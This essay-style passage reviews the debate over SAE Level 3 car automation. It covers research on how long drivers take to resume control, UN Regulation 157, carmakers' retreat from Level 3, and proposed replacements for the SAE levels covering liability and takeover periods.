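Koopman suggests three ways to make a Level 3 car safe:

- Add driver monitoring that works even when the driver has no part in the driving.
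- Restrict the feature to conditions in which stopping in the lane is acceptably safe, and make the car detect every failure that affects driving and at least stop in response.
- Build a Level 4 system instead.

The monitoring option comes close to making the Level 3 user a supervisor again. Koopman wants the driver to pay enough attention to react to vehicle failures, "just as with Level 2". J3016 requires only that the user be "receptive" to such failures, and under its note 2 the user need not supervise. Someone who is reading can be receptive to a jolt or an alarm but can't supervise a car.

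Inagaki argued that a camera that checks whether the driver is looking ahead makes sense at Level 2, but a Level 3 user has no duty to look ahead, and requiring it would remove the point of the feature. He also asked whether people can concentrate on work, or relax, if they may have to drive at any moment. A camera can still check that the user is awake and in the seat, which fits J3016 better but doesn't show how quickly the user could make sense of the traffic. Koopman added that monitoring would be easier if the system always warned of vehicle failures, so that the user didn't have to detect them by feel.

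If a car can always stop safely by itself, a slow takeover is mostly an inconvenience. Takeover times matter most for a Level 3 car that relies on monitoring, or that does only what J3016 requires.

### How long drivers take

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on handovers. They measured takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, one of their sources, covered 520 takeover cases. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds.

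A minority of drivers take much longer than that average. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. These were not emergencies, so the slowest drivers may have seen no reason to hurry. Still, a system designed around the average driver would leave some people without enough time.

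A car also covers a lot of ground while it waits:

| Time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (average of the means) | 45 m | 98 m |
| 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| 19.79 seconds (slowest mean) | 330 m | 715 m |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest non-urgent takeover) | 428 m | 928 m |

Researchers call the time between the request and the system's limit the "time budget". The studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and many experiments use seven. In a 2013 experiment at 120 km/h, Gold and colleagues found that drivers responded faster when they had less time, taking 2.10 seconds on average with a five-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a seven-second one. A faster response isn't necessarily a good one, and Gold and colleagues found that drivers had a poor grasp of the situation even with seven seconds.

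In a 2024 experiment at 60 km/h, Wu and colleagues tested giving drivers 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds to take over. They recommended 15 seconds, although the mean response time never exceeded about 3.5 seconds. Drivers need the remaining time to understand the traffic and choose what to do.

Very long budgets have drawbacks too, because drivers may treat a request as a false alarm if nothing seems wrong when it arrives. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend an adaptive budget, which adds a buffer to the takeover time the system predicts for the individual driver. Across the studies they compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of six seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

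By that measure, ten seconds would be enough for a typical driver. But an adaptive time budget works only if the system can predict the problem, as it can with the end of a motorway but not with a burst tyre.

### After the first touch of the brake

A takeover continues after the driver touches the brake, and Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) measured this later phase in *When Context Dominates*. In a simulator at Villanova University, 38 licensed drivers with an average age of about 28 each faced six takeovers. In half of them, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped there. In the rest, a crashed or stationary car blocked the left lane. Before each takeover request, the drivers were doing nothing else, having a conversation or performing a spoken memory task.

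The researchers timed the manoeuvre from the driver's first input until the driver had passed the hazard, stopped or changed lanes. When drivers had no other task, this took about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds for the car. Drivers also braked harder and less steadily for the pedestrian. The conversation and the memory task did not significantly change how long the manoeuvre took.

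A manoeuvre may take a long time because a careful driver slows down early and gently, so we can't add these 15 seconds to the takeover time and conclude that drivers need a much longer warning. The experiment does show that the type of hazard can matter more than the distraction, at least when the distraction leaves the driver's eyes free, as both tasks did. The results are therefore little guide to how someone who looks up from a film would respond.

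Simulators have a more basic limitation. Participants know that researchers are testing them, so they expect something to happen. An afternoon in a simulator also can't reproduce the months an owner might go without an urgent request, and the evidence on automation complacency suggests that those months would make the owner less ready to take over.

Tests in real cars don't solve this problem. Liang and colleagues report an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But these were presumably test drivers who were already watching the road. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle tests with young, experienced and attentive participants, and cautions that their takeover times are somewhat shorter than those of ordinary drivers.

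### What UN Regulation 157 adds

The best defence of Level 3 is that regulators can require much more than J3016 does. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to slow the car to a standstill if the driver hasn't taken over at least ten seconds after the request. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* notes that the regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is present and available.

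This deals with most of Inagaki and Sheridan's objection, since the system keeps control when the driver doesn't respond. The feature can still be Level 3, because J3016 treats an emergency stop in the lane as failure mitigation rather than as the fallback. Koopman calls this "splitting wording hairs", but he accepts that it could be safe in the right conditions.

When Koopman wrote in 2021, the regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. He thought the reasoning was that stopping in the lane might be safe enough in a traffic jam, where the cars behind are also moving slowly. But he still wanted the car to respond to every failure that affects driving, because hitting the car in front at 60 km/h would be serious.

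An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, which considerably weakens the traffic-jam defence. On a fast motorway, a car stopped in a live lane is itself a hazard, and a driver approaching at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in ten seconds. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by having the car move to the shoulder, but a car that can always do so is more or less a Level 4 system.

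The regulation also doesn't apply in the United States, which isn't a party to the UN agreement behind it, so a carmaker could sell a Level 3 car there without meeting this requirement.

### Who still wants Level 3?

Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* describes BMW and Mercedes-Benz as leaving Level 3 for now. BMW isn't offering its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, though it is still developing the technology, according to Padeanu (2026) in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes-Benz has dropped Level 3 from its new cars in the United States because the system was too limited in real conditions, according to Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* ("Mercedes-Benz suddenly drops advanced autopilot from new cars in the US").

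Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready, but shelved it before release. The Chinese news report *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* ("Three big carmakers retreat together"; 快科技, 2026) attributes the decision to cost, technical challenges and doubts about demand.

Other companies are still moving towards Level 3. General Motors plans to introduce an "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and later extend it to its large petrol SUVs and pickups, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. In China, companies are testing the first Level 3 models on roads in designated areas, but the cars on sale reach only Level 2, Economic Daily reported in December 2026. Volkswagen's Chinese business has a permit to test Level 3 cars in Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in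 *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

The makers mainly cite demand, cost and limited usefulness for the withdrawals, which don't show that drivers failed to take over in time. Mobility Global, an automotive data firm quoted by 快科技, blames the narrow operating conditions, the high cost and how rarely people use the feature. These commercial problems are connected to safety, because the narrow conditions also make a stop in the lane tolerable. A maker that widens them to attract more buyers needs a better backup for the driver, which makes the car more expensive.

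The pullback also makes it harder to learn from experience. A large crash record would be better evidence than any simulator study, but Level 3 cars have probably driven too little, and in conditions that are too easy, to produce one. Even a crash-free record in slow traffic would be weak evidence that handovers are safe at 130 km/h.

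## What could replace the levels?

Most of the proposed replacements for the levels classify cars by whether the person has to drive, watch or do neither. They largely classify ordinary cars and robotaxis the same way, but they put Level 3 cars in different categories, and some have no category for them.

### From five modes to four

In April 2021, Koopman proposed five "modes" for consumers and legislators as a complement to the levels, which he left to engineers. The modes differ in who does three jobs: driving, keeping the driving safe, and handling a driver's other duties, which J3016 leaves out, such as buckling up children or dealing with the aftermath of a crash.

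| Mode | Driving | Driving safety | Other safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Human | Human | Human |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Human | Human |
| Automated | Vehicle | Vehicle | Human |
| Autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Road testing | Vehicle | Trained safety driver | Human |

A low-speed shuttle with a conductor is Automated, because someone still has to look after the passengers. A robotaxi with no staff on board is Autonomous, and must handle a flat tyre or a battery fire by itself. Both could be Level 4 under J3016. Supervised includes Level 3 as well as Level 2, because Koopman worries about vehicle failures that come without warning.

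Nine months later, Koopman's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes* (2022) cut the list to four modes: driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing. Koopman also dropped the rough mapping to the SAE levels because he now thought it would "import baggage that could compromise safety".

Steering marks the boundary between the first two modes. A car with adaptive cruise control is in driver assistance, and once it also steers continuously, it is in supervised automation. Supervised automation has two requirements that J3016 avoids. The car must monitor its driver effectively, and it must be reasonable to expect ordinary drivers to be at least as safe as they would be in a comparable car without automated steering. Koopman would treat a car that falls short as defective, so his category is partly a safety claim. That makes it more useful to a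 buyer than "Level 2" but harder to assign, because a maker and its critics could disagree for years about whether a feature meets the requirements.

Koopman also doubted that ordinary drivers could safely supervise a car that turns at intersections. He would probably class such a car as a test vehicle, which only a trained safety driver may operate. That would prevent most owners of Tesla's Full Self-Driving from using it, and he acknowledged that the idea might be controversial. In 2024 he made a milder proposal, to regulate "Level 2+" together with Level 3.

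### One trip under both schemes

Suppose a commuter drives through town with adaptive cruise control on, joins a motorway and switches on lane centring, then reaches a stretch where the car lets the driver read. Under J3016, the active feature is first Level 1, then Level 2, then Level 3. Under the 2022 scheme, the car goes from driver assistance to supervised automation and then, if it qualifies, to autonomous operation.

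The difference matters when the car reaches roadworks it can't handle. A Level 3 feature issues a request to intervene, and the commuter has to put down the book and drive. Koopman would let people take control whenever it is safe, but "a human driver can never be forced to assume control involuntarily". The car could offer to hand over, but if the commuter kept reading, it would have to stop in a reasonable location by itself.

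A feature that lets the driver read but depends on them to take over can't count as autonomous operation. It can't count as supervised automation either, because that mode requires the driver to watch the road. This leaves no place for a feature that does only what J3016 requires at Level 3. Its maker would have to design it to stop safely without help, or tell the driver to watch the road. A traffic-jam feature that stops in its lane might still qualify as autonomous, depending on what counts as a "reasonable location".

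Handing control back to the driver is also harder under this scheme. Koopman wants the car to confirm, before any mode change, that the driver understands it and can do the new job. This is a sensible response to mode confusion, but in practice a manufacturer would have to settle for a proxy, such as a button press followed by steady steering.

### Liability during a handover

The 2022 scheme makes "the vehicle automation" responsible for safety in autonomous operation, but software can't pay damages. Koopman therefore worked with William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, on a version that legislatures could adopt. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) uses four modes: conventional, supervisory, autonomous and testing. Supervisory mode covers cars that steer themselves but still rely on a human, so it includes both Level 2 and Level 3.

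Koopman and Widen (2023), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, propose a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver". A court could find it negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired person would have in similar circumstances. Koopman (2023) explains in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* that the manufacturer would be responsible. Someone hit by a car that ran a red light could then base a claim on that, without having to find the fault in the car's software.

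Supervisory mode needs extra rules because the human driver also has duties. The car must monitor the driver effectively, and the driver must intervene when they can reasonably be expected to know that they should. Koopman and Widen would bar any finding of contributory negligence against the driver for a set part of the takeover period, meaning that a court could not treat the driver's carelessness as a partial cause of the harm.

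Suppose a car asks its driver to take over and hits a stationary lorry two seconds later. If the protected period were ten seconds, the driver could not share the blame for reacting too slowly. If the crash came after 20 seconds, a court could consider whether the driver should have acted.

UN Regulation 157 gives drivers ten seconds to take over, but Widen and Koopman question whether that is always enough. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (JURIST, 2023), they point out that a car may already have put the driver in an unrecoverable position when it requests a takeover. The takeover studies also give reason for doubt, because the slowest drivers took more than 20 seconds even without an emergency. A fixed period makes the law predictable but will be unfair to some drivers.

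A feature's level doesn't determine who faces criminal charges. Widen and Koopman compare two fatal crashes in the JURIST article. Uber described its robotaxi in Arizona as Level 4, while Tesla described the Autopilot feature in a California crash as Level 2. Prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel in both cases. The Uber safety driver pleaded guilty to a felony, and the Tesla owner pleaded no contest. Widen and Koopman warn that a court could also hold a Level 3 user responsible while the system is driving, whatever the manufacturer promises in the owner's manual.

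Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, argues that existing product liability law already offers a path to shared responsibility without new liability rules, partly because carmakers have worked to win drivers' trust in automation. The *Benavides* verdict, which assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla, supports this. But that trial began more than six years after the crash, and few people with only minor damage to their cars could afford the experts. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman calls for product liability to be a last resort.

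Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) opposes bills that would assign liability for both product defects and negligent driving, describing such rules as premature and unnecessary for safety. The case for waiting is stronger for driverless cars than for supervised ones, which are already common and the subject of lawsuits.

### "How to work together"

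Canellas and Haga, who study how people work with automation in aviation and the military, argue that any one-dimensional scale of what a machine can do hides how much the person and the machine depend on each other (*Unsafe At Any Level*, Communications of the ACM, March 2020). This deeper objection also applies to Koopman's modes.

Some critics see a Level 2 driver as roughly like the member of a two-person team who lacks the instructions but may have to finish the work at any moment, without notice, and will take all the blame if the team fails. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human, a practice known as "leftover allocation". Nobody has checked that the leftover tasks make sense together or that a person can do them.

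A table that assigns "steering" to the car and "watching the road" to the driver doesn't show how hard it can be for the driver to know when to brake. In Koopman's example, a fire engine is stopped on the highway. The driver is responsible for avoiding it, but the right moment to brake depends on whether the car has detected it, which the driver often can't tell. Koopman points out that a driver who waits to find out may wait too long.

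Canellas and Haga exaggerate when they say the levels focus solely on the automation. The names do, as in "Partial Driving Automation", but J3016 also sets out the human's role at every level, and they quote its list for Level 2. Their better point is that listing the human's duties doesn't mean people can perform them.

Some critics want designers and regulators to move from "who does what" to "how to work together", which would mean designing for the limits of both the human and the automation and supporting the human during a takeover. They cite Thomas Sheridan, who originated the idea of levels of automation in 1978 and later explained that he never meant it as "a prescription for designing automation". They also cite a 1989 US airline task force that questioned whether the maximum available automation is always appropriate.

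Canellas and Haga offer no replacement categories, and leave open whether regulators should apply the levels better or replace them. A law can't easily use "good teamwork" to define which cars it covers, but it could define them another way, perhaps even by level, and then require manufacturers to show that ordinary drivers can do the tasks left to them.

### Do plainer names help?

Koopman's case for new categories rests partly on the claim that people misunderstand the levels. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, in *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, tested whether a plainer scheme would help. In July 2018, 292 drivers completed their online survey. Of these, 111 saw the J3016 names and definitions, and 181 saw a consumer version in one of three wordings.

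For each of six categories, participants read the name and definition, then ticked which of four tasks they would have to do: brake and accelerate, steer, monitor the environment, and respond in an emergency. They got a point for each task they correctly ticked or left blank. Participants averaged 2.77 out of 4, and random ticking would average 2.

| J3016 name | Consumer name | Better understood |
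|---|---|---|
| No Driving Automation (0) | Intervention Technology | J3016 |
| Driver Assistance (1) | Assisted Driving | Consumer |
| Partial Driving Automation (2) | Supervised Driving | No significant difference |
| Conditional Driving Automation (3) | Self-Driving Test Vehicle | Consumer |
| High Driving Automation (4) | Conditional Self-Driving | J3016 |
| Full Driving Automation (5) | Driverless | No significant difference |

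The consumer scheme did better than the SAE levels in two comparisons and worse in two, and one of the better results is doubtful. The scheme had no equivalent of Level 3, so Seppelt and colleagues compared Level 3 with a different kind of system, a test vehicle under professional supervision. At Level 2, where a misunderstanding can easily be fatal, the plainer wording made no significant difference, even though the researchers gave the consumer scheme a small advantage by using its best-scoring wordings.

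"Conditional Self-Driving" averaged about 1.6, which is worse than guessing. "Intermittent Self-Driving" and "Part-Time Self-Driving" did no better. The question may partly explain these low scores, because someone whose car drives itself only on highways could reasonably answer that they would still have to steer elsewhere.

The participants averaged about 62 years old and were recruited through university websites, so they don't represent all drivers. They also had the definitions in front of them, which buyers usually don't. Both groups did best at the extremes of the scale, so Seppelt and colleagues suggested a simple split between "driving" and "riding". The split seems promising, particularly for telling Level 2 drivers that they are still driving, but this survey didn't test it.

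### Two boxes, or eyes and hands

Insurers had already proposed a similar split. The 2017 paper *Defining & Regulating Automated Driving*, by Avery and Knight, calls Levels 1 to 3 "Assisted" and Levels 4 and 5 "Automated". A car would count as automated only if the driver could legally ignore the driving completely, at least for defined parts of the journey. In an assisted car, the usual restrictions on phones and other distractions would still apply. A Level 3 user would have to behave much like a Level 2 driver, which would remove the main reason to buy Level 3.

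Avery worked for Thatcham Research, which modelled future claims for the British insurance industry, and he and Knight write openly about the industry's interest in liability and cost. Level 3 is difficult to price, and a car that stops in a fast lane because its driver didn't respond to a takeover request could lead to "catastrophic claims". Still, their model predicted that emergency braking and similar features would prevent about ten times as many crashes as Level 2 and 3 systems would cause, and they did not conclude that assisted driving was harmful overall. But carmakers can fit emergency braking without automating the steering, so this is a weak argument for the automation itself.

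Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, presented a scheme in 2023 based on whether drivers must keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Nelson Law's *I Can See Clearly Now that SAE J3016 is Gone* lists its four categories: eyes-on/hands-on, eyes-on/hands-off, eyes-off/hands-off, and no driver. An eyes-off car may prompt the driver to take over when it reaches the limit of its design domain, but has to stop safely if the driver doesn't. Inagaki and Sheridan favoured much the same design.

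The terms "eyes-on" and "hands-off" are easy to picture, and "eyes-on" tells drivers the most important thing, which is that they must watch the road. Whether their hands are on the wheel matters less, because they have to watch just as closely either way. The categories also match Mobileye's business plan, which is to sell a hands-off system for one type of road, collect data, and then upgrade it to eyes-off. Like the SAE levels, they therefore give carmakers a series of steps to move up.

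### Where the Level 3 car goes

The proposals disagree most about a car whose driver may read but must take over when asked:

| Scheme | Main basis for sorting | Place for a Level 3 car |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman, 2021 | Who does each job | Supervised |
| Koopman, 2022 | The driver's role | Autonomous if it can stop safely alone, otherwise none |
| Widen and Koopman | Responsibility for safety | Supervisory |
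| Avery and Knight | Whether the driver may ignore the road | Assisted |
| Mobileye's scheme | Eyes and hands | Eyes-off, if it can stop safely alone |
| Seppelt and colleagues | Who is responsible for safety | None |

A Level 3 user is a passenger until the alert sounds and a driver soon afterwards, so no single label can fully describe the role. "Supervised" is a useful warning, but it makes a Level 3 user who is reading sound as negligent as a Level 2 driver doing the same. Widen and Koopman accept the mixed role and handle it with rules about timing. Koopman's 2022 scheme and the insurers' split come closer to removing the problem, because they would effectively stop manufacturers from offering Level 3 as J3016 defines it.

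A separate category for testing is a clearer improvement because it doesn't depend on the manufacturer's intention. Koopman would base it on whether the car may do something dangerous that an ordinary driver couldn't handle. A regulator would still need evidence to judge this.

### The cost of changing the law

Pennsylvania's Senate Bill 965, introduced in January 2022, used Levels 3 to 5 to define the vehicles it covered. Koopman read it as allowing an unlicensed 12-year-old to be the fallback driver of a heavy lorry. He also thought a company could call its robotaxi Level 3 and use a click-through agreement to make a back-seat passenger responsible for pressing a panic button. He admitted that these were aggressive readings and that some of the gaps were probably drafting errors.

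New categories wouldn't have closed those gaps. A law about "supervisory" vehicles would be just as weak if it didn't require the supervisor to have a licence and sit within reach of the controls.

Legislators also can't simply swap the old terms for new ones. If a state replaced "Levels 3 to 5" with "supervisory and autonomous", its automated-vehicle law would then cover every car with lane centring and cruise control. Koopman would welcome tighter rules for those cars, but a legislature might not want the same permits or insurance requirements for them. To keep the law's old scope, the legislature would have to divide supervisory mode, which would bring back a boundary that the change was meant to remove. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, Koopman offers to discuss moving the boundary.

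Losing a shared vocabulary would also be a drawback, especially if each state picks a different replacement. Even Koopman still uses "Level 2" and "Level 4" when writing about supervised and driverless cars.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines self-driving without using the SAE levels. A vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, which rules out Level 2. Some authorised features require a "user-in-charge", the Act's term for a person who, while the feature is engaged, is in position to control the vehicle but isn't controlling it.

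In Britain, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. But the car can issue a "transition demand", and the immunity ends when the time to respond runs out. Britain has therefore kept the forced takeover that Koopman's 2022 scheme forbids, while giving the user a protected period much like the one Widen and Koopman propose.
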